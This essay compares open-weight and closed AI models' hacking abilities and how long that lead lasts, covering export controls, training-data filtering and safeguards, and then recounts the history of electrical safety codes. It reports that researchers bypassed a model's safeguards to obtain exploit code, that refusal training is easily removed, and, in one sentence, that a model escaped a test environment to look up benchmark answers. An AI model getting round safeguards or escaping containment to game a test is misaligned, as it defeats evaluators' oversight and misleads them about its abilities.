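Early testing suggested that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was well behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American governments' institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model must turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for each stage it reaches. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a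 wide margin* gives an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. The leading models reached the last stage, running any code the attacker likes on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 reached it for none.

On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading models. But it did finish the whole attack once in ten tries, while the best closed models finish six or seven times. The institutes had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so those models' results reflect what they can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. K3's own safeguards stopped nothing. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, reports a similar pattern. K3 was much steadier than GLM-5.2 on long attacks, but on the firm's hardest set it made progress without producing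 any verified solutions.

Moonshot published the weights of the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it does about as well as Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences, though neither model finished the hardest one. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June, 148 days before the Kimi weights came out.

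The July and December results can be reconciled because, when the leading models have just jumped in ability, a model a few months behind them will score much lower. AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held while the ability of openly available models has risen. Risk can therefore rise even if the lag stays the same. The models arriving some months late were mediocre at hacking in 2025 and are good at it in late 2026.

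### Other ways to measure it

Estimates of the lag in general ability are mostly similar. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets about 4.4 months by comparing how long a task each kind of model can complete.

The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored as well and the release of the open model's weights. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights were released on 1 December. The lag grows until someone releases a better open-weight model, and by 3 December K3.1 Pro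 was 93 days behind.

The model's lag was 64 days for general ability but 148 for hacking, and part of this large difference may come from the tests. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or otherwise, to do well on public questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. Raschka also counts only from when customers can use the closed model, but notes that its developer may have reached that level privately earlier, which would make the real interval longer.

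### Why a lead persists while abilities spread

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of what happens as training gets cheaper. A developer invests a sum of money *i*, which buys a number of computing operations that depends on the price of chips. Those operations produce a level of performance that depends on how good the training methods are. Performance is therefore *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *f*ₕ represents the hardware and *f*ₐ the algorithms, and both functions improve every year.

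The improvement makes a given level of capability less expensive to reach over time, so more people can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given sum also buys a better model over time, which helps even the biggest spenders, and they call this the performance effect. Training a program to label a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, but by then the leading companies had moved on to other tasks.

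In the figures that Pilz and colleagues cite, the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and the computing needed for image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of training by a factor of nearly thirteen in two years. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the factor is ten, some dangerous ability costs $1 billion to train today, and three developers spend $1 billion, $100 million and $1 million on each model.

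| Year | Cost of training the ability | Who can now afford it | What $1 billion buys, at year 0 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | The leader | $1 billion of training |
| 2 | $100 million | The mid-sized company as well | $10 billion |
| 4 | $10 million | No one new | $100 billion |
| 6 | $1 million | The small group as well | $1 trillion |

The leader stays far ahead even as the ability spreads to everyone. If all three budgets stay the same, the mid-sized company is always two years behind. If the leader raises its spending tenfold every two years, its year 2 model would cost $100 billion to train at year 0 prices. The mid-sized company can't match that model until year 6, so the lag grows from two years to four.

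A fourth developer that spends $500 million and publishes its weights would need the cost to fall only by half, which takes about seven months. The small group would then have the capability too, more than five years earlier, because it could use the published weights instead of training its own. Pilz and colleagues recognised that publishing weights lets others get around the cost barrier, and this has turned out to matter more than anything else in the model. The best-funded developer willing to publish its weights therefore determines the lag that concerns a regulator.

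Since 2023 the leaders have kept reaching new abilities first, as the model predicts. Pilz and colleagues also expected them to widen their lead by spending more and keeping their methods secret, but there is little sign of that. SemiAnalysis estimates that open models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in early 2023, until July 2024, but matched GPT-4o, released in May 2024, by that December. (Raschka's index puts the open model of July 2024 only 71 days behind, so the early part of this trend is uncertain.) According to 4o4-ai's summary of his views, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert is surprised that closed models did not pull further ahead, given how much more computing power their developers have. He adds that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), he treats the long run as more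 a question of economics than of ability. That seems right, because someone has to keep paying to develop models that are then given away.

A continuing lead gives only partial protection. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their better models for defence, for instance to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This works less well where attack is inherently easier than defence. Even with a very good predictor of protein behaviour, defenders may not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a somewhat worse one.

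### What developers can do before release

A developer can release a closed model in stages, starting with a few trusted partners and then widening access or stopping, depending on what happens. It can do the same with an open-weight model only until it releases the weights. Moonshot offered K3 through its own service for about eleven days before the date it had promised to release the weights, and K3.1 Pro for twelve. That was long enough for the British and American institutes to test K3 and publish a warning, but far too short for anyone to act on one. Holding the weights back longer would do little harm to the public, but it would put the developer at a disadvantage because rivals might release first.

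A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro, removing material related to cyberattacks so that the model would not go beyond what is freely available. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The older K3 had solved 33.3%.

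So about five sixths of the improvement survived the filter. AISI's finding that K3.1 Pro hacks about as well as Mythos 5 also concerns the filtered model. Moonshot met its own modest standard, since by its count a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%. But one careful developer can do little alone, because an attacker who wants the capability that the filter removed can download DeepSeek's model instead.

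Hacking is probably a hard case for this method. A model that can repair a program has to recognise what is wrong with it, and no developer will remove programming from the training data. Knowledge about particular pathogens may be easier to separate from the rest of biology, although the Kimi figures are no evidence either way. A determined user who had the missing material could also train the model on it.

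The remaining option is to build safeguards into the model. Most open-weight models have some, usually because the developer trained them to refuse harmful requests. AISI says that people with access to the weights can often reverse this training easily. AISI hardly needed to do so in its own tests, because V4-Pro refused tasks only occasionally and complied when asked again a few times. Researchers are looking for safeguards that would survive further training, but AISI concludes that no current approach guarantees safety, though combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk.

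A closed model can lose its safeguards if its weights leak. Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public, and Mythos 5, which it gives to selected defenders, are the same underlying model. Much of the difference between them lies in classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the conversation and block requests that look like attacks. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still gets nothing useful. The models and classifiers run on computers that Anthropic or its partners control. If Fable 5's weights leaked, anyone who had them could run the model without the classifiers and would have something close to Mythos 5.

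### Chips and hosts

Limits on chips are meant to keep rivals from training the strongest models. Moonshot, which trained K3, is the obvious test case. Constantin notes that the White House accused it in July 2026 of using banned Nvidia chips. According to The Decoder, Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, also accused it of distilling Anthropic's model Fable, which means training K3 on Fable's answers. Either the controls failed to keep banned chips from Moonshot, or Moonshot got within months of the frontier without them. Neither possibility shows that the controls were useless, because nobody knows how long the lag would be without them. Moonshot also says that changes to its design and methods made K3 about two and a half times as efficient to train as its predecessor, a gain equivalent to having two and a half times as many chips.

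The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 has strong general scores but weak exploits. Anthropic's classifiers block answers about advanced attacks, so a model trained on the answers that get through would pick up general skills but not hacking. If so, the safeguards on a closed model also slow down those who copy it. The effect can't have lasted long, though, because K3.1 Pro had closed the gap with Mythos 5 less than four months after K3's launch.

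Some dangerous models don't need many chips. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-3. They worry that similar specialised tools could help someone design a weapon. A limit that applies only to enormous training runs would not cover these tools.

Running a model takes chips too, and for a while the size of models will help regulators. K3 has nearly three trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up about 1.5 terabytes, far more than an ordinary home computer's memory can hold. Most people who want to use such a model will have to rent machines, so a host can turn an attacker away.

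A host's checks have weaknesses, however. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so an attacker whom one company turns away can try another, perhaps in another country. A criminal group or a government can buy its own machines. Hosts can't rely on high spending to identify attackers, since a whole run at a simulated company network costs $1.19. If Toner is right about how soon such abilities will fit on a gaming chip, attackers may not need to rent machines for long. Control over hosts can therefore extend the lag for the largest open-weight models further, but by an unknown amount.

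### The American order of June 2026

Governments can also treat a model as a product that needs an export licence. When the United States tried this in June 2026, the control worked quickly but was poorly suited to AI models.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could have access to the Mythos and Fable models, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The letter still allowed Americans to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable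 way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this directive had no transparent process or technical basis. It said that by the same standard almost no developer could release a new model, because nobody knows how to make safeguards that can never be bypassed.

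The law was also uncertain. Mayer Brown says this was the first time Commerce had treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Under the letter, remote use of a model also counted as an export. But in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. If the new interpretation stood, it could apply to any host with foreign customers. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government never published the order.

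On 26 June a second letter gave certain trusted partners an exemption for Mythos 5. The same day, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models to a small group first. On 30 June Commerce told Anthropic in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

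By then Anthropic had tested what the Amazon technique had unlocked. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Moonshot's older Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but others can check it. If it is right, the order withheld nothing that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests, and promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

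The order showed that a government can withdraw a closed model worldwide in an evening, which no one could do to K3.1 Pro. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who were using it to find and fix flaws. They lost access for at least 14 of the 148 days before an open-weight model caught up, although they may have kept the older Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said its other models were unaffected.

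### China's draft rules

China has since proposed export controls of its own. The draft of 16 October 2026 adds 40 technologies to a national list, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve critical information infrastructure, defence or central government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Other technologies would need a licence.

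The draft's scope is nearly the opposite of the American order's. It covers installing a restricted model abroad but not remote access to one, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. These rules seem meant more to protect valuable technology and state secrets than to keep hacking tools from spreading, although AsiaOne also reports that the commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one of its aims.

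The lag depends heavily on Chinese policy because the best open-weight models are Chinese. On Raschka's figures for 3 December, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind, and would have been 177 days behind if no Chinese developer had ever published weights. A complete Chinese ban on new releases might therefore roughly double the lag, at least until developers elsewhere filled the gap, but it would not remove existing copies. There is no sign that Beijing wants such a ban. Mozilla says Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

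### What a few months buys

Nothing in this record suggests that controls at the source can keep a particular ability scarce for years once a well-funded developer is willing to publish. They can probably keep it scarce for a few months, and perhaps somewhat longer if governments and hosts cooperate. Pilz and colleagues reasonably say that oversight of the biggest spenders helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time".

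A delay of a few months is enough when one organisation can fix the problem for everybody, as when Mozilla and others used early access to Mythos to repair important software. But a repair that becomes public before it reaches users can reveal the flaw to attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned such repairs to Firefox into working attacks for six releases.

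The same delay helps much less for a water company with twenty-year-old control equipment, or a hospital that can't switch off its scanners to update them. Even if the flaw is known and the repair is free, their machines will still be vulnerable when the open-weight model is released. Against biological weapons, a few months' delay is useful mainly as a warning, because vaccines take so long to prepare. For source controls to provide real protection, a government would need to stop the capability from being published at all. If a government ever tries this, it should concentrate on biology, where the case for an exceptional restriction is strongest.

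A delay also gives researchers time to study a model that acts against its users' intentions while its developer can still monitor it and shut it off. It is unclear how much of what they learn applies to another developer's open-weight model. K3 made news in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, and by then its weights were due to be public.

The lag hardly matters for accidents, because the clinic's agent can misread a date whether its model is the best in the world or six months old.

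## How electrical risk was brought under control

Most early electrical fires were accidents too. Someone ran a wire too thin for its current, made a bad joint, or hung an arc lamp, which could drop burning specks of carbon, above a pile of cotton. In the usual account, nobody rationed generators. Insurers and engineers wrote wiring rules, inspectors checked the work, and people eventually felt safe in wired houses. This account fits fires inside buildings fairly well, but it doesn't fit deaths in the street, and it leaves out much of what the suppliers had to do.

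### The first wiring rules

The New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of fire insurers, issued requirements for electric lighting in October 1881, eleven months before Edison opened his first central power station in the city. Wires had to be able to carry 50% more current than their lamps needed, have two coats of insulation, and run where an inspector could see them. Arc lamps needed glass globes closed at the bottom to catch the hot carbon. If the current came from another building, the wires needed a shut-off where they entered. To get permission to use electric light, an owner had to send in a description of the lamps, an electrician's estimate of the current, and a three-foot sample of the wire.

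In February 1882, the Phoenix Fire Office, a London insurer, published rules by Musgrave Heaphy. The Society of Telegraph Engineers and of Electricians followed in June with its own *Rules and Regulations for the prevention of Fire Risks*, which a committee had prepared in six weeks. No wire was to get hotter than 150°F, and a wire that felt even slightly warm in ordinary use was too small. Every main circuit needed a fuse, a piece of soft metal that melts and breaks the circuit when the current is too strong. Nobody was to use gas or water pipes to complete a circuit. Wires within reach of rats and mice needed a hard casing.

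The committee thought the main danger came from the ignorance and inexperience of the people who supplied and fitted the equipment. Its main remedy was to have skilled electricians supervise the work. This is good evidence for the usual story, since some of the best electrical engineers in Britain thought in 1882 that the installer mattered most.

The first six of their 21 rules, however, concern the dynamo, which generates the current. (The society's successor counts 19 rules, five of them about dynamos, but the text contains 21, six of them about dynamos.) The dynamo should stand in a dry, dust-free place, on an insulating bed if possible, with its conductors numbered and easy to inspect. In 1882 a customer with electric light often had a dynamo on the premises, so these were partly rules for installers as well. They covered how to house and maintain a dynamo, but did not limit who could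 own one or how powerful it could be.

The engineers' society wrote its rules faster than it could get them adopted. Insurers and consulting engineers preferred their own, and by 1899 Britain had at least 26 sets, according to *A brief history of the IEE Wiring Regulations* from the IET, the society's successor. A contractor wiring a house had to satisfy both the company that supplied the current and the company that insured the householder, and their rules could differ. The insurers did not accept that the society had any authority over them. By 1916, 34 years after the first edition, more than 50 insurers had adopted the society's rules.

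### The New York conference

The Americans had the same problem and dealt with it faster, though their first attempt failed. In 1890 the National Electric Light Association, which represented the power companies, met delegates from fourteen insurance organisations at Cape May, New Jersey. They set up a joint bureau, which produced a national code. The bureau's president never convened it again, and the insurers went on amending the rules without the electrical industry. By 1896 five different bureaus were judging electrical work in New York City alone.

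About twenty men tried again on 18 and 19 March 1896, at the first meeting of the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules in New York. The insurers sent several people, including William Merrill, an electrician who worked for the National Board of Fire Underwriters. The electrical engineers, architects, fire engineers, street railways and power companies also sent delegates, as did General Electric, Westinghouse, the Bell telephone company and two telegraph companies. The men who ran inspection in Boston and Pittsburgh came too. The group had five sets of rules to work from, three American and two British, printed side by side.

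The suppliers arrived with complaints. C. H. Wilmerding, the power companies' president, said they often had to throw out large stocks of material because a rule had changed. James Ayer described inspectors who insisted on glass and porcelain tubes around the wires in breweries, where the workmen broke them. Frank Ford, speaking for the street railways, had just finished a ferry house next to his own power station. The insurers' rules barred him from lighting it with railway current, so he would need a special machine costing twice as much as the wiring. The architect Alfred Stone objected to paying for two or three patented kinds of insulated tube when he thought well-insulated wire in a plain pipe would do.

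Merrill had a good answer to Ford. Railway current ran at 500 volts and returned through the ground, and the safeguards engineers proposed for using it in buildings depended on someone looking after them. Merrill knew of a mill out west where a workman had run a bare wire indoors to the motor and told the occupant that a covered wire wouldn't work, because the trolley wire was bare.

Some manufacturers favored strong rules. Charles Scott of Westinghouse argued that a high standard would protect makers of good equipment from cheap competitors, provided it did not make the work too expensive. Stone had argued that the moral force of the delegates' work would depend on whom they represented. S. Dana Greene of General Electric accepted the point and joined in recommending that manufacturers attend future conferences without a vote on the rules.

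The longest arguments were about wires and fuses. Current heats a wire, and enough heat ruins the insulation. Arthur Kennelly, a consulting engineer whose measurements everyone in the room relied on, explained how to set a limit. The hottest wire a person can keep a hand closed around is about 50°C. If the air in summer reaches 30°C, the current can be allowed to warm the wire by up to 20 degrees. The code must set its limit somewhat below that, because people overload their wires. Rules that London engineers issued in 1888 had in effect allowed a rise of 10 degrees, the National Board allowed about 14, and the British government had just settled on about 17. For the same thick wire, one American code therefore permitted 175 amperes and another 218.

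Kennelly would not choose the margin himself because he regarded it as a matter of judgment, whereas the heating could be measured. E. V. French, an inspector for a group of factory insurers, had put 240 amperes through a slightly thinner wire, only about 20 more than the looser code allowed for wires in the open. After ten minutes the insulation was so soft that a finger left a print in it.

Fuses were in a worse state. William Brophy, who inspected wires for the city of Boston, called the fuse "little better than a delusion and a snare". One delegate had found that even good fuses might carry 75 to 175% more than their rating. Another had heard of a fuse marked 50 amperes that had carried 140 amperes for over six months. Some makers used "five amperes" to mean the current a fuse would carry safely, and others used it to mean the current at which the fuse would melt. An attendant in Chicago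 said that a fuse marked 50 was for fifty lamps, when it was for fifty amperes.

Nobody present could offer a better fuse, and the delegates rejected a committee to invent one. Kennelly proposed that the code instead state how much excess current must melt a fuse, and how quickly. He expected good manufacturers to then make fuses that met the test. Francis Crocker, the engineers' delegate, saw no fundamental difficulty, because the physics was "very simple and definite" once someone specified the fuse's length, position and surroundings. Francis Jones of the Postal Telegraph Company suggested shaping the holders so that a large fuse would not fit where a small one belonged.

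The conference gave the drafting to a committee of seven, three from insurance organisations and the others from the engineers, architects, street railways and power companies. The committee was to collect criticism from around the country and report back, and each organisation would then decide whether to accept the result. Delegates from nine associations, none of them a manufacturers' group, voted unanimously to recommend the finished text, which appeared in 1897 as the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code*.

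The new code mainly revised existing rules. Merrill had told the conference that most American insurers and cities already used the National Board's earlier rules, with New York City the main exception. The new code had 72 rules, covering power stations, outdoor lines, indoor wiring, fittings and ships. It settled the dispute over the thick wire by allowing it to carry 210 amperes with rubber insulation and 312 with weatherproof insulation. The lower limit was meant to stop heat from slowly spoiling the rubber.

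### Underwriters Laboratories

The conference had also struck out a list of approved wires because, as Stone pointed out, a maker could win approval with an excellent sample and then sell something worse. The chairman knew of cases where manufacturers had changed a wire to meet a competitor's price. Merrill agreed that the names could go, but he warned that a specification alone was useless to an inspector in a small town. The inspector might read that insulation must withstand 550 volts after two weeks in water and three days in lime water, but he could not tell by looking at a coil whether it would pass.

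*A Symbol of Safety* (Brearley, 1923) describes how Merrill went to Chicago to inspect the wiring at the World's Fair of 1893, after insurers in Boston had turned down his proposal for a laboratory. He set up a laboratory above the stables of the insurers' fire patrol, with one helper, a clerk and about $350 of equipment. The business became Underwriters' Laboratories in 1901, and from 1903 the National Board paid for its expansion. The book's stories are flattering because Underwriters' Laboratories held the copyright, but it describes procedure in detail.

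A manufacturer first submitted a sample. The engineers often suggested improvements, then tried hard to break the sample because they assumed careless people would use the product. They put one batch of switches through six thousand operations. Their report went to a council of outside experts, and the council for electrical goods had 48 members by 1923. If the council approved, an engineer visited the factory to check that it could mass-produce the article to the same standard as the sample.

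Labels, which began in 1906, came only after that. An inspector checked the first batch against a handbook that set out every test, and the manufacturer had a copy. Inspectors later visited regularly, sometimes unannounced. The manufacturer could not alter the product, even to improve it, or move production to another factory without consulting the laboratory.

Merrill thought the factory visits mattered more than the original test. In a 1914 speech, reprinted in *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012), he said that 60% of the work took place outside the laboratory. His inspectors visited about 1,000 factories and had used some 40 million labels in the previous year. For some industries, they also collected and retested goods that customers had used for months or years. He called it a fallacy to judge a factory's whole output by one sample.

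Brearley tells of a manufacturer with twelve plants who had thought the visits unnecessary because his own standards were stricter. The visiting inspectors found that his plants were ignoring his instructions and that none of his own inspectors were rejecting faulty goods. He needed three years to fix everything. Another manufacturer was so pleased to pass that he gave four engineers a thousand-dollar watch each. They handed the watches to the president, who made the manufacturer take them back.

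The label was valuable because of insurance. Insurers calculated premiums from schedules of hazards, so they wanted to know which fittings made a building more likely to burn. The laboratory told them, and property owners, contractors and dealers began to ask for listed goods. At an auction in Brooklyn in 1922, a case of electrical receptacles sold for ten dollars a hundred after the auctioneer told bidders they were approved. When the buyer found that they weren't on the list, the auctioneer had to resell them, and the best bid was four dollars.

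Manufacturers paid for at least some of this inspection, which could have tempted the laboratory to be lenient. But the companies that had set up the laboratory for their own benefit would have to pay for any fires that leniency caused. This was a considerable safeguard, and perhaps a better one than the engineers' honesty about watches.

### How voluntary rules became hard to ignore

None of these bodies could make law. An insurer could charge more for a badly wired building or refuse to cover it, which put strong pressure on a factory owner who needed insurance to borrow money, but much less on someone who carried no insurance.

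Cities filled part of the gap. Morris Mead, who ran Pittsburgh's Bureau of Electricity, told the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules that the insurers had enough power in some places, but others needed an ordinance. He did not want rules that began with "Please, will you". Pittsburgh had adopted the insurers' rules and printed them with the laws that let its inspectors enforce them. Massachusetts required every city to appoint an inspector of wires. Rules that had started as advice thus gained legal force one city or state at a time. Britain moved even more slowly, bringing household wiring under its building regulations only in 2005.

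The supplier could also refuse to connect a customer. British power companies were not supposed to connect anyone until they were reasonably satisfied that the customer's wiring would not leak more than a set amount of current. Suppliers also had their own reasons to want good wiring. In a letter read to the conference, an electrician at Edison's company in Boston said that customers tended to fit brighter lamps, and more of them, after the wiring was finished. The wires were then too small, the lights were poor, and the customers blamed the company, so it wanted thicker wires than fire safety alone required.

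Those later changes were a weakness in the system. W. J. Jenks, who had brought the letter, explained that an owner could double the current by changing the lamps, or add a motor or a new branch line, without the insurer knowing. A customer might also switch to a competing power company with a different voltage. At half the voltage, the same lamps need twice the current. An insurance inspector in one city with competing suppliers wrote that his office was constantly making people put in heavier wires.

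Some installers avoided inspection. Brophy had little trouble with established firms in Boston, but others undercut them, did poor work and concealed it from the city and the insurers. Some told customers that the fire department had given them the right to string telephone wires across the street. They put up the wire and took the money, and then the city's inspector pulled the wire down.

Fifteen years after the first New York rules, Merrill told the conference that people were breaking every clause of the code somewhere every day. Codes, inspectors and insurers evidently did not produce general compliance quickly, even for a cause of fire that everyone in the room understood.

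### The attempt to cap the voltage

The practical version of Edison's wish to ban alternating current was a limit on its voltage. Delivering the same power at a lower voltage wastes more of it in the wire. A line delivers power equal to its voltage multiplied by its current, *P* = *VI*, and loses power as heat equal to the square of the current multiplied by the wire's resistance, *I*²*R*. If a company raises the voltage tenfold, it needs a tenth of the current to deliver the same power and wastes a hundredth as much in the same wire.

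A transformer, essentially two coils of wire around an iron core, can change the voltage of alternating current because the current reverses direction many times a second. A company could send the current through the streets at 1,000 volts or more and reduce it to 50 or 100 at the customer's building. The direct-current systems of the 1880s had no comparably cheap way to change voltage. Edison's had to generate power at roughly the voltage his lamps used, so they needed a great deal of copper and a power station nearby.

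In June 1888, after several deaths from street-lighting wires, an electrician named Harold Brown wrote to the *New York Evening Post* to demand that the city limit alternating current to 300 volts. Under that limit, a line that ran at 1,000 volts would have needed more than three times the current to carry the same power, and would have lost eleven times as much power in the wires unless the company bought eleven times the copper. The limit would have removed most of the advantage that Westinghouse, the leading seller of alternating current, had over Edison.

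Edison let Brown use his laboratory and assigned an assistant to help him, Arthur Kennelly, who later explained safe wire temperatures to the 1896 conference. In July 1888, Brown gave a public demonstration at Columbia College in New York. A dog survived direct current at up to 1,000 volts, then died from alternating current at about a third of that voltage. Critics objected that the earlier shocks had weakened the animal.

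In August 1889 the *New York Sun* published letters taken from Brown's office showing that he had been working closely with Edison's company and another of Westinghouse's competitors. The following year Edison went to Richmond to speak for a bill to limit voltages in Virginia, but the legislators rejected it.

Brown's connection with Edison damaged the campaign, but the proposal itself also had faults. High-voltage direct current, which ran many of the arc lamps in the streets, could also kill. Cities wanted cheap light over long distances. A limit at the generator applied equally to 1,000 volts on an insulated underground line and 1,000 volts in a kitchen. In 1892 Edison's company merged with one that sold alternating current, forming General Electric, and the campaign lost its main sponsor.

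Brown and Edison were right that the voltages in the street could kill, and the wiring rules reflected the same concern about high voltage indoors. The British engineers had proposed in 1882 that nobody inside a building should be exposed to more than 60 volts of alternating current. The American code of 1897 imposed stricter rules on installers above 300 volts and stricter ones again above 3,000, though Crocker thought the 300-volt line came from the voltage of a common lighting system. The code let companies generate at high voltage but restricted where they could bring it.

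### What the suppliers had to do

Fire insurers did little about the tangle of telegraph, telephone and lighting wires over New York's streets, perhaps because they lost nothing when a repairman died on a telegraph pole. An 1884 state law ordered the wires underground by the end of 1885, but the companies mostly didn't comply.

On 11 October 1889, a telegraph repairman in New York named John Feeks touched a line that was in contact with a high-voltage line elsewhere. He died in the wires above a lunchtime crowd. The mayor ordered the removal of dangerous lines, but the lighting companies obtained an injunction. When a court lifted it in December, the city's crews cut down poles and wires with axes, leaving many streets dark. The fault was in the overhead lines, so no electrician working inside a building could have saved Feeks. The government had to compel the suppliers to act, and it did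 so only after years of delay and a public death.

In Britain the national government regulated electricity suppliers from early on. Under an act of 1882, a company that wanted to lay mains under the streets generally had to get powers through the Board of Trade, a government department, which attached safety regulations. Francis Jones of the telegraph company warned the 1896 conference that expensive standards would "stagnate the whole business, as the board of trade did in London", but he gave no figures. The same act also frightened investors by letting a local authority buy a company's works after 21 years, which Parliament extended to 42 in 1888. The slow start of British electricity is therefore weak evidence against the safety rules.

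One of those rules dealt with a danger that good house wiring could not remove. A transformer keeps the street's voltage out of the house only while the insulation between its coils holds. Ayer had seen thunderstorms puncture that insulation. The lamps went on burning normally, so the household had no warning. In Massachusetts, 2,000 volts had reached people through lamp sockets and killed them.

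British regulations called for a device that would cut off the supply if high voltage crossed to the low-voltage side of a transformer. Ayer had designed one and used it at home for five years, but he knew of no American manufacturer. Kennelly suggested connecting the low-voltage side to the ground to prevent a dangerous voltage from building up there. Ayer worried that this would strain the transformers. The National Board of Fire Underwriters' 1897 code kept transformers out of most buildings, and American rules did not require grounding for ordinary house circuits until 1913.

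The first eleven of the code's 72 rules covered power stations and other rooms with electrical machinery. A competent person had to be on duty wherever generators were running. Staff had to test circuits for leakage every day, unless an instrument did so continuously, and keep the results for the inspector. Other rules applied to outdoor lines. A street railway, for example, had to be able to shut off one section of its wire so that firemen could work there.

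The code allowed bare bus bars, the thick metal strips that carry current behind a switchboard, but the disagreement over them shows how insurers' priorities could differ from a city's. Ayer thought that low-voltage bars mainly endangered the owner's machinery, and that the owner should be free to take that risk. Brophy replied that the public would hold his department responsible if someone died, so Boston could not allow bare bars at high voltage. Merrill observed that 80% of the country's plants had uncovered bars and would be hard to change.

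The claim that electrical safety came through codes and installers is only partly right, because rules for suppliers developed alongside rules for buildings. The supplier rules dealt with dangers that customers could neither see nor control. Still, nobody had to show that a dynamo was harmless before selling it, and the attempt to cap its voltage failed. Where the customer owned the dynamo, which is the closest counterpart to downloaded weights, the buyer, the installer and the insurer did most of the safety work.

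### Why the system worked

Electrical failures usually left evidence. Even after a fire destroyed a building, an investigator could often find the melted wire or the wrong fuse. Insurers also kept statistics, which Merrill used to tell the conference that burn-outs were most often caused by current escaping into pipes and other metalwork. Leaks were harder to notice because electricity has no smell, but an instrument could find them before anything burned. The punctured transformers were an exception that shows why such evidence mattered. The lamps gave no sign of trouble, people died, and the remedy took years.

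The organisations that wrote the rules also lost money when the rules were bad. The factory insurers at the conference covered about $700 million of property. Such companies had good reason to pay for tests and inspectors, and to listen when Stone complained that expensive wiring put customers off. But their financial interest was limited to fires in insured buildings. Only governments had both the power and the duty to prevent deaths in the street and protect uninsured owners.

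Inspectors could find the wiring they needed to check because it stayed in the walls of a building with an address. One delegate described the Dakota, a New York apartment house where almost all of the twelve-year-old wiring was still in working order. Even if a dishonest wireman left town, the city could condemn the work he left behind. Inspection lost much of its value when owners altered their systems without telling anyone.

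The physics also stayed the same. The same current heats the same wire equally in Chicago and New York, and by 1914 Merrill's two laboratories were getting identical results from the same tests. Engineers could therefore argue about the margin of safety, change one number, and keep the rest of the table. Materials did improve, however, and voltages rose. Wilmerding did not expect any rule to last twenty years, but he wanted rules to last long enough for a company to use up its stock.

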